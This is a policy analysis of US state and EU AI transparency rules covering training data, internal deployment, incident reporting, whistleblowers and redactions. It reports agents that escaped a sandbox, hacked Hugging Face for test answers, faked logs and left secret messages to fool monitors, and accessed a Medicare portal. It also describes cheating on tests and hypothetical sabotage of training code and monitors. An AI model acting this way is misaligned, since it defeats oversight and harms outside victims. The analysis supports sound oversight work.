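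Three groups would gain most from such disclosures. Copyright holders want to know whether a company used their work, because otherwise they can't easily negotiate a licence or decide whether to sue. AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose whether its data includes copyrighted material, but for a model trained on a large part of the internet the answer will nearly always be yes. The sources or owners of the datasets, which the developer must also disclose, are more useful to copyright holders. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", so a developer could name a broad collection without giving further detail.

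Privacy advocates want to know whether companies trained models on people's messages, photographs or medical details. Here too, the law requires companies to answer only about their datasets as a whole. Someone who once described an illness on a web forum could learn that the data contains personal information, but not whether it contains her own.

Researchers want to know about training data for different reasons. If the data included the questions in a well-known test, the model's score may reflect memory more than ability. Researchers can also use the data to help explain biased answers, or why a model knows so much about a dangerous branch of biology. This last use links training data to the catastrophic risks in SB 53, although neither law requires a company to make that link. Collection dates and descriptions of how the data was cleaned give researchers some clues, but to settle such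 questions they would usually need access to the data itself or a way to search it.

The EU's rules on training data are more specific. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of what it trained on, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template separates public datasets, datasets licensed or otherwise obtained from third parties, material collected from websites, users' data and synthetic data. For material from websites, a company must name the crawlers (programs) that collected it and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken, though smaller companies face a lighter rule for this list. Companies must also describe how they respected copyright holders' requests to opt out.

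A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her book could learn from an AB 2013 disclosure that the data included copyrighted works, and perhaps which collections they came from. The European summary might also show that the company took a lot of text from a website that hosts pirated books, but the company would not have to name her book in either document.

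## What would it disclose about its internal use of AI models?

Companies publish a transparency report when they release a model, but by then the model may already have done important work inside the company. Companies often use new models for AI research before the public can use them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects some examples that companies have made public. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

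### Risks that arise before release

Suppose Alder, the invented large developer, trains a model called Heron and never offers it to customers. Heron writes training code and generates training data for Alder's next model, which Alder releases. If Heron is misaligned, or if an intruder has tampered with it, it could put exploitable weaknesses into the code, skew the data, or distort the research meant to make the next model safe. Charnock and colleagues list all three dangers. They also worry that someone might steal such a model, or that a few insiders might misuse it with nobody outside the company watching.

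SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report on Heron, because Alder never deployed it. Alder must publish a report on the next model, but none of the items the law requires in that report would make Alder disclose that Heron helped build the model.

People who see only released models can also misjudge how fast AI is improving. METR's autumn 2026 estimate of the research speed-up at Anthropic took unreleased models into account. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress had stayed the same, apart from one jump at Mythos. He thinks that argument fails once METR's figures for unreleased models are added. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.)

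### What the existing rules ask for

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally. In AGORA's copy of the law, the company must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and tells the office about in writing.

The duty to summarize "any" assessment covers only those the company has actually made. Alder's framework must cover internal use, but Alder decides what tests to run and how often. SB 53 does not list facts that the summary must contain. Alder could therefore write that it had assessed Heron for loss of control and judged the risk low, without saying that Heron wrote most of the company's training code.

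Alder could also leave out how much of its research is now done by AI. SB 53's disclosure rules cover only catastrophic risk, and a research department that runs almost entirely on AI doesn't count as a catastrophic risk by itself, even if it makes every other risk arrive sooner.

It's also unclear what California will do with the summaries. The law requires the office to review companies' incident reports, but the same section doesn't require it to review the internal-use summaries or publish anything about them.

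New York's law has a similar duty. Charnock and colleagues cite provisions that require companies to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use and to cover that risk in their frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring companies to disclose what the models do. A signatory's model report must describe how the model has been and will be used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". But a company sends that report when it puts the model on the market. That is late if the model has already spent months on internal research, and under this wording a model like Heron might never need a report.

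Charnock and colleagues complain that neither California's law nor the European code specifies what information about internal use a company should disclose. CSET similarly criticizes the early transparency mandates for not focusing on signs that AI research is becoming automated. Outsiders therefore depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, which CSET calls patchy.

### Which models count as internally deployed

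Charnock and colleagues, who are researchers at MATS Research in Berkeley, try to supply the missing list. They begin by changing the usual definition. Earlier writers had defined internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues instead define an internally deployed model as one that a company uses for "privileged tasks", which materially shape its AI research, its development work or the infrastructure it runs on. Their examples are:

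- AI research and development, and machine learning engineering;
- generating training data;
- evaluating models;
- research on alignment and safety;
- maintaining the core systems for developing and deploying models.

This definition applies whether or not customers can also use the model. If Alder released Heron next month, the older definition would stop applying to it that day, even though Heron would still be writing the same training code with the same access. Charnock and colleagues use a separate term, "unreleased models", for those that only the developer can use. These carry some extra risks because outsiders have more trouble assessing what a thief could do with them.

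The definition is weaker on misuse by insiders. An executive who secretly used Heron to break into a rival's network would not be giving it a privileged task, because hacking a rival does not shape Alder's own research or infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues reply in general terms that a company is very likely to use an unreleased model for privileged tasks as well, so it would have to report on the model anyway. This is probably right, but most of their questions about usage would then concern the research and not the hacking. SB 53's phrase "internal use" is not limited to privileged tasks.

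### The questions a company would answer

Charnock and colleagues sort their proposed disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Because companies may not answer everything, they name four questions to prioritize, one from each category.

| Category | Priority question | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do the models' abilities differ from those of the public models, for instance in hacking? | How do the models score on public tests relevant to automating AI research? |
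| Usage | What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and by what methods? | Do the models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards apply to the models? | Has the company tested whether it can get a model to fool its monitors consistently? |
| Governance | Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how does it plan to respond? | Roughly how many employees have access to the models, and how senior are they? |

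An outsider would learn much more from these answers than from "we judged the risk low". If Alder said that Heron worked without human direction for days at a time and that experts reviewed 5% of its changes to the training pipeline, a regulator would know that a mistake could affect a lot of work before anyone noticed. The answer about access would help show whether a handful of people control a very powerful system.

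Charnock and colleagues would like companies to disclose this in a separate, regular report, because a system card is tied to the release of one model and might leave out ongoing work that didn't feed into it. They propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its models. They admit that "significant change" needs a better definition, and point to a suggestion by Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Under that suggestion, a company would update its report when something undermined its safety case, meaning its structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. The length of the report would depend on how much the risk had grown.

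### Trade secrets, races and other objections

Each category of disclosure has drawbacks for the company, and sometimes for everyone else. Charnock and colleagues usually respond to objections by suggesting that the company can publish a general summary and give the details to a regulator or a trusted evaluator. This answers some objections better than others.

The main objection to disclosing capabilities concerns competition. If Alder reveals that Heron belongs to a new family of models, its rivals learn of a major training run long before they otherwise would. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators and auditors first and publishing after a short delay. They also want companies to disclose what share of the computing they use to run models goes to internally deployed ones. A sudden rise in that share could alarm rivals into automating their own research faster. Where publishing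 the figure might fuel such a race, they would let companies give it only to regulators, or to third parties under a confidentiality agreement. That seems right, though the public would then not see one of the most informative numbers on the list.

Another objection is that repeated testing takes a lot of computing and skilled work. Charnock and colleagues reply that leading companies already report the relevant scores when they release models, and would need new scores only after a major internal update or every 90 days. They concede that the best models may be close to the maximum score on some of these tests. If so, those tests would not be very useful.

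Usage reports could reveal how a company organises its research, including a use for AI that its rivals haven't thought of. General descriptions such as "coding assistance" would reveal little and go only slightly beyond what companies already say. Embarrassment is a harder problem, since Alder might not want even a regulator to know that nobody checks most of Heron's work. Charnock and colleagues accept that they can't remove this concern, but argue that companies benefit from finding dangerous practices early. But Alder could get most of that benefit by investigating privately and telling nobody. A legal duty may therefore be necessary, because the benefit gives companies less reason to report problems than to look for them.

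The security objection applies mainly to safeguards. A detailed account of how Alder monitors Heron could help a hacker get past the monitors. It could also help a misaligned model, since models learn from published text. By Charnock and colleagues' reasoning, Alder can safely describe how it trains its models to behave well, because that rarely exposes a specific weakness. But it should share the details of monitors and classifiers, which catch particular violations, only with trusted outsiders over secure channels.

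There is some evidence that giving such details to outsiders improves security. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Companies can also publish these details, at least in outline, as OpenAI did when it described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment.

The governance objections concern incentives more than secrets. A company that must report what it finds may decide to look less closely. SB 53 already has this problem, because a company that makes fewer assessments has fewer to summarise. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews, which would make companies less afraid of scrutiny. But a confidential finding can still get a company into trouble with a regulator, so requiring companies to answer fixed questions would probably help more. Alder,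 for example, would have to say what share of changes its experts reviewed, whether or not it had ever studied the risk.

Charnock and colleagues also raise the possibility that a company could use rivals' disclosures to argue that its own governance needn't improve because someone else's is worse. They don't answer this directly. Companies can already compare themselves with rivals' published frameworks, so better disclosure would add to an existing problem. It might also help critics show that such a comparison was wrong.

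### Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants federal law to require companies to report on the automation of AI research. In October 2026 it proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, Defense One). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a broader blueprint for federal law, had already described a detailed reporting system in August.

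Under the August blueprint, an AI developer would file a confidential report each quarter on how far it had automated its research. If it discovered a material change between reports, it would have four business days to file again. The blueprint borrows from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which file quarterly financial reports and additional notices when something important happens in between.

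ARI gives three reasons for treating this subject separately from other risks. Automated research could accelerate every other danger, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, until safety standards couldn't keep up. Human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so it would be harder to start collecting this information later. And experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI would lead to runaway acceleration or would stall. Companies hold most of the evidence that could settle the question, and they have reasons to keep it private.

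The quarterly report would rely on figures that an outsider could audit. The main example is the share of computing devoted to autonomous work in each of four broad categories. Congress would set the categories in the statute and leave the measurement rules to a regulator. A company could include its own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement.

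Each filing would also assess human review against ARI's test of "meaningful oversight". The conditions include that people can and do intervene before an AI's work enters the wider research process, that they have enough information and resources to check that the system is safe, and that the review procedures give them real control over autonomous decisions. The AI must also produce work slowly enough for a supervisor to check each action properly.

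Without that last condition, a company could easily mislead people. Suppose Heron makes 50,000 changes to Alder's code in a quarter, and Alder reports that human experts reviewed every one. If five engineers each spent eight hours a day on this for 60 working days, they would have less than three minutes for each change. A reader who saw only "100% reviewed" would think the oversight was excellent. ARI would also require companies to report the share of outputs that people examined, so a regulator could see both how much they checked and whether they had time to do it properly.

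A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep the required records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. That should make companies less tempted to avoid learning things they would have to disclose, although ARI would let regulators use the findings when judging whether a company had followed its own framework. The public would see summaries only for the category that covers safety, evaluation and oversight, along with the government's periodic industry-wide reports.

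### How the two proposals differ

Charnock and colleagues mostly ask whether a company is using its models safely, while ARI's August filings would mostly show how much research the models do without people and whether people can still supervise it. Their choice of figures reflects this difference. ARI relies most on shares of computing, which Charnock and colleagues include in their full list but not among their four priorities.

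ARI's version of the computing figure is also better defined. Charnock and colleagues ask how much internal computing goes to internally deployed models and how much to others, and at one point they describe the others as public models. But under their own definition, a public model can also be internally deployed. If Alder's engineers write training code with a model that customers use too, it's unclear which group that computing belongs in. ARI avoids this problem by counting autonomous work, whichever model does it.

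Reporting shares of computing can still leave out the most dangerous use. Heron might use 40% of Alder's computing for routine experiments and far less than 1% to rewrite the code that monitors it, but the rewriting would matter more. Asking who reviews changes to the training pipeline would come closer to revealing this, so a regulator that adopted ARI's filings should add that question.

The proposals also cover different companies. SB 53's revenue test exempts Birch, the invented start-up, from summarising its internal risks for the state. ARI's proposal would cover any frontier developer that had spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year, so Birch would have to file if its investors had paid for that much training. The spending test is better for internal use, since a start-up with few customers could still automate its research. Charnock and colleagues do not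 propose a threshold, because they are writing mainly for developers and for regulators who already have the power to ask for this information.

Both documents propose regular reports, with extra ones after important changes, and both would keep the details confidential while making limited summaries public. They aren't entirely independent, since Charnock and colleagues thank Iskandar Haykel, the principal author of ARI's blueprint, in their acknowledgements.

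Similarly, the Institute for Progress (IFP) has asked Congress to require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated AI research. The Trump administration has focused more on incidents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a task force that is considering mandatory reporting by AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Incident reports would not show how much of a company's research AI had taken over if nothing had visibly gone wrong.

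### What companies volunteer now

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", a category that includes work done under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to rate the work.

The figures are good evidence that Claude's role grew substantially in six months. If Anthropic used the same method throughout, a consistent bias in the ratings would distort the level more than the trend, and a rise from almost nothing to a quarter is too large to be a small error. Outsiders have less reason to trust the 26% itself, because it depends on where Anthropic draws the line between leading and helping, and on whether its models judge other models' work as a human expert would. Another company could report 40% and be less automated than Anthropic if it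 simply counted tasks and Anthropic weighted them by importance or time.

Nor does the index reveal how much faster the research is going. Imagine 100 days of research work, of which AI leads 26 days' worth:

- If AI finishes its part instantly and gives no help with the rest, people still need 74 days, and the work goes about 1.35 times as fast.
- If AI also halves the time people need for the rest, the total falls to 37 days, which is 2.7 times as fast.
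- If the 26 days consist of minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run, the important work goes no faster at all.

METR addressed speed more directly. It estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was roughly twice as fast as its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times. METR thought that AI's own work on research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that its staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. The two figures are compatible, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for computing time to run her experiments, and people aren't very reliable judges of their own productivity.

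Readers of METR's report also can't check some of its most important reasoning. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow further acceleration, and METR said that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted too. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation, which assumes that nothing slows the trend, puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Readers can't use the redacted analysis to test that assumption.

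The question affects Anthropic's own commitments. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders could make that argument only because METR had seen information about unreleased models. Anthropic's index alone would not have been enough, because it measures a share of work and the threshold concerns speed.

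In July 2026, OpenAI voluntarily published an account of pausing the internal deployment of one of its models. An outsider can infer that OpenAI is willing to pause internal use and has done so at least once. But the company chose which case to write about, and what the pause suggests depends on how many internal deployments there were. One pause in three deployments would suggest a lot of caution or a lot of trouble, while one in 300 might mean that OpenAI rarely checks for problems. Charnock and colleagues considered asking companies how many internal deployments they had running at any one time, but left the question out as a lower priority.

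## What would it report when something goes wrong?

OpenAI could choose whether to tell the public about the deployment it paused, but SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. An event qualifies if it fits any one of four categories. The table is based on AGORA's copy of the law.

| Kind of incident | What must happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
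| Weights breach | Someone gets into a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury as a result |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Harmful loss of control | A frontier model gets out of control | Death or bodily injury as a result |
| Deception of the developer | A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | None |

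A stolen model therefore counts as an incident only if the theft causes death or physical injury, and the same goes for a loss of control. Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that a company might have to report before any harm occurs, and it has the most conditions.

The legislature narrowed the definition while considering the bill. According to the California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis, amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Heron, the model that Alder uses for its own research, Alder wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone got hurt.

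Or suppose one of Alder's public models helps a terrorist make a nerve agent that kills 30 people and injures nobody else. Nobody stole the weights, Alder didn't lose control of the model, the model didn't deceive Alder, and the toll is below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Read literally, the law doesn't require Alder to report this to the state. A court might interpret the wording on catastrophic harm to cover a smaller disaster of the same type, but Alder's lawyers would have a good argument that no report was required.

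New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so these gaps exist in all three states.

### Deadlines and recipients

The states differ more on timing. Illinois's ordinary deadline is 72 hours, according to both Morrison Foerster and the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed. The New York column is based on the New York State Senate's text.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
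|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer... | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has | has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
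| Ordinary reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| First yearly summary due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose an Alder engineer finds strong evidence on 1 March that Heron has been falsifying records to fool its monitors, and an Alder committee concludes on 12 March that this was a critical safety incident. In Illinois, the report would be due by 4 March. New York's text gives two starting points without making clear which controls, so Alder might argue for 15 March. In California, the deadline would be 16 March if Alder "discovered" the incident when the engineer found the evidence, or 27 March if it did so when the committee reached its conclusion.

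The 24-hour report goes to whichever police force or public safety agency suits the event. But this rule applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses the danger, which limits its use as a warning. If Heron escaped and got into the system that runs a hospital's ventilators, Alder might notice the imminent danger before any patient was harmed. Because the loss of control would not yet have injured anyone, the text doesn't seem to require a warning unless Heron had also deceived Alder in the way the law describes. Alder would presumably call the hospital anyway, and other laws might require it to.

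The reports can be very short. Each state's form calls for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A company may amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. Members of the public can also file reports. The agencies must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

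Individual reports are exempt from public-records requests, so the public sees only the anonymised yearly summary that each agency sends to the governor and legislature. If California receives only one report in a year, the state can't say much about it without revealing the company. The summaries in New York and Illinois may be more useful because they must also include suggested changes to the law and any other information the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. An agency could use this to discuss events that no company had to report.

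### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible.

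Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the state definition soon afterwards in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report any of this. Three kinds of incident are easy to rule out. Nobody died or was injured, so the event was neither a weights breach nor a harmful loss of control as the law defines them. It was not catastrophic harm either. Hugging Face said that the agents had reached only five customer datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

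Some experts doubt that OpenAI lost control at all. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to that description. She thought people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function (the score an AI system is trained to maximize) on a task that OpenAI had directed the system to do. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so her objection could matter a great deal if an incident hurt someone.

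That leaves deception of the developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every means available to complete the task. METR's investigation, published in late August, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faked logs look like deception, and if OpenAI relied on those logs to watch the agents, faking them would also have subverted its monitoring.

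The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't help OpenAI. It covers only an evaluation designed to bring out "this behavior", and OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception of its own staff. Arnold and Llerena also think the incident arguably falls outside the exception.

The hardest condition is that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries far from mass death or a billion dollars of damage. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents seem to have done both. OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Still, a raid on five datasets is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk than an intrusion into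 a power grid would be.

California officials decided the law didn't apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He said this more than two weeks before METR published its findings about the faked logs. Given those findings, one could reasonably argue that OpenAI should have filed a report, though a court could read the law differently.

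A report might not have added much, because OpenAI had already told the public more than SB 53's form requires. Arnold and Llerena list many questions that OpenAI's voluntary account still left open, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. The form doesn't include any of these questions.

### The Australian Medicare portal

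In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

This event seems further from California's definition than the Hugging Face intrusion, and on the bare facts it fits none of the four kinds of incident. The agent entered a government portal, not a model's weights. There is no sign of harm on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI may have lost control of the agent, but a breach of medical privacy isn't a bodily injury, however serious it is for the patients. Access alone doesn't show that the agent deceived OpenAI. OpenAI could have taken two months to find out because the agent hid its actions, but poor monitoring would explain the delay equally well. This is again only a reading of the text, and evidence that the agent had hidden its actions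 could change it.

If the event had qualified and all three laws had been in force, OpenAI would have had to learn of the access on or after 26 August for a report on 10 September to meet California's 15-day deadline. That report would have missed the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois even if OpenAI had learned of the access on 31 August.

The time between June and August wouldn't have counted toward the reporting deadline under any of the laws, because the deadline runs from when the company finds out. A company that monitors its agents badly can therefore report much later than one that monitors them well and still be on time. A report to California also might not have reached the victim. SB 53 allows officials to forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments.

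### How much should companies have to report?

Other events from 2026 fell outside the definition. Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes similar to OpenAI's, and none of them triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local adds a May incident, first reported by Reuters, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

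California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face intrusion. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to IBTimes UK, his complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public, which would be about a third at most. No court has tested the allegations, and a loss of control isn't necessarily a successful attack.

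A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". AI models misbehave in small ways all the time, and if companies had to report every episode, a state office could easily miss the serious ones. METR found earlier in 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version.

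Companies also have legal reasons to prefer a narrow rule. A large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to report, so its lawyers would probably tell it to report everything if the definition were broad and vague. Each report could also help the state build a case against the company. Bonta's lawsuit makes this worry more credible, since the complaint relies partly on what OpenAI told investigators. A company that expects its reports to end up in a complaint may decide to look for fewer problems. But a narrow rule doesn't protect companies from lawsuits, because Bonta sued OpenAI over an event that the state considered unreportable.

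Arnold and Llerena want a much wider definition. They argue that if a law covers only mass death or enormous damage, companies will report only events the government would hear of anyway. They also think the rule on deception is backwards, because a company must work out whether the model really deceived it and whether the event shows an increased risk before it knows whether it has to report. A report is supposed to help the government answer those questions.

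They would have companies report an event if it is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Such events could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and safety or security failures. The theft of a model or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. An agency could adjust the list as people learned which events matter.

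They have several ideas for keeping the costs down:

- A company dealing with an emergency could file a simple notice first and a full report later.
- Less urgent events could have longer deadlines.
- Companies could combine and anonymise some reports, so that they wouldn't suffer for finding problems.
- The narrow categories in the current laws could remain, but would trigger more demanding disclosures.

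Research on voluntary reporting gives this approach some support. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts. The systems differed in what counted as reportable and what information they requested, and their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. The researchers' own system accepts every kind of flaw, hazard and incident, but requires only six fields and uses a few early questions to sort the reports. They define an incident as an event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to one. By that definition, the Hugging Face intrusion was plainly an incident, and so was the access to the Medicare portal if it broke any policy.

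Longpre and colleagues designed their system mainly for outsiders who find flaws in AI products, whereas SB 53 concerns what companies must tell the state. Their work shows that a broad system can have a short form, but not how many reports a state office would receive or whether it could handle them.

The number of reports would depend on which events a legislature required companies to report. Suppose that in one quarter Alder's agents try 3,000 times to break the rules of a test. In 40 cases they get past a security control, and in two of those they reach a computer that belongs to someone else. Reporting every attempt would be useless, but reporting the 40 might be manageable. Reporting the two would take Alder very little time, and would cover events like the Hugging Face intrusion and the access to the Medicare portal. Concern about trivial reports is therefore a good argument against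 requiring companies to report every attempt, but a poor one against requiring them to report any unauthorised entry into an outside system.

New York's legislature passed a wider definition in 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act covered known cases of critical harm "or one of the following incidents", as quoted in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The state replaced this with California's definition in 2026. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes that earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

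OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, has also publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. Fortune (2026) reports that it made the request about a month after it learned of the intrusion. OpenAI has already disclosed some of its own failures, so it has an interest in a rule that would make its rivals disclose theirs, but that is no reason to think the rule would be bad.

### Employees who report dangers

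A company can report only what it has noticed, and it may be reluctant to decide that an event qualifies as a reportable incident. An employee who thinks an event should have been reported can sometimes go to the authorities. SB 53 and Illinois's law protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California uses a slightly wider definition of an incident to determine who is covered. It includes a breach of model weights that damages property, but it doesn't add to what the company must report.

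A covered employee can report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the frontier AI law. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she doesn't have to be right. The company can't silence her, by contract or otherwise, and it must tell covered employees about their rights.

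In both states, a covered employee can report to the attorney general (including through a hotline), a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. In Illinois, she can also report to the state's emergency management agency. Neither law lists journalists or the public, so an employee who published her concerns on social media would have to rely on other laws for protection.

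In both states, a large developer must also set up an internal process for employees to report anonymously. It must give the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. California's SB 53 contains these same requirements, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the process as an improvement on that law.

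California gives employees more help in court than Illinois does. An employee in California first has to show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to pay her lawyers' fees if she wins, and can protect her with a temporary order while the case continues. Illinois's law contains none of these rules and creates no private right to sue, so an employee there would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

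Employees can report some events that companies don't have to. Suppose Priya works on the team that monitors Heron when its weights are stolen. Alder doesn't have to report the theft until someone gets hurt, but Priya can tell the attorney general straight away if she has reasonable cause to believe the thieves pose a danger of the required kind.

Her colleague Tom, who works on billing, has less protection. SB 53 preserves other employees' right to report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but an unreported theft that injures nobody isn't a violation unless Alder has also broken its own framework. Contractors aren't covered employees either, which is a significant gap if a company uses them to test its models. Even Priya might not be able to use SB 53 to report something like the access to the Medicare portal, since a breach of privacy may be unrelated to catastrophic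 risk.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. It copies most of California's legislative findings but leaves out the one that calls whistleblower protections a key instrument of transparency, so the omission was probably deliberate. The findings don't explain why, but one possible reason is that New York's general labour law already protects workers, including contractors and former employees, who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law isn't limited to people who work on AI risk, so Tom might be better protected in New York than in California. But the RAISE Act doesn't require AI companies to set up an anonymous internal process or send employees monthly updates.

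A federal law could give employees in every state the same protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, serious dangers or violations of federal law. The bill went to a Senate committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

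## What may be kept secret, and who should see the rest?

Most of what companies and employees report to the state under SB 53 is not public. A company may also redact parts of the documents it must publish, and the company itself decides which parts.

### What a company may black out

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a frontier developer may redact a published document where this is necessary for one of five reasons:

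- to protect its trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it;
- to protect its own cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
- to protect the national security of the United States;
- to comply with another federal or state law.

Embarrassment and fear of a lawsuit aren't on the list. The word "necessary" should also limit how much a company redacts. If Alder, the invented large developer, could protect a trade secret by removing one number, it would have no good reason to remove the whole page.

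The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must also keep the full text for five years. Alder might write that it removed two paragraphs on how its filters detect questions about pathogens, because they would help people evade the filters. A reader would then know roughly what was missing. A note reading "removed for safety reasons" would be nearly useless, but Alder could claim that anything more specific would be dangerous.

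No official approves redactions in advance, and SB 53 doesn't expressly give any agency the right to see the full text. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and could then try to obtain the missing passages through the court. But he would need some reason to suspect a redaction before seeing the text it covers. Under SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, the attorney general would have received redacted records but could have asked for unredacted copies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

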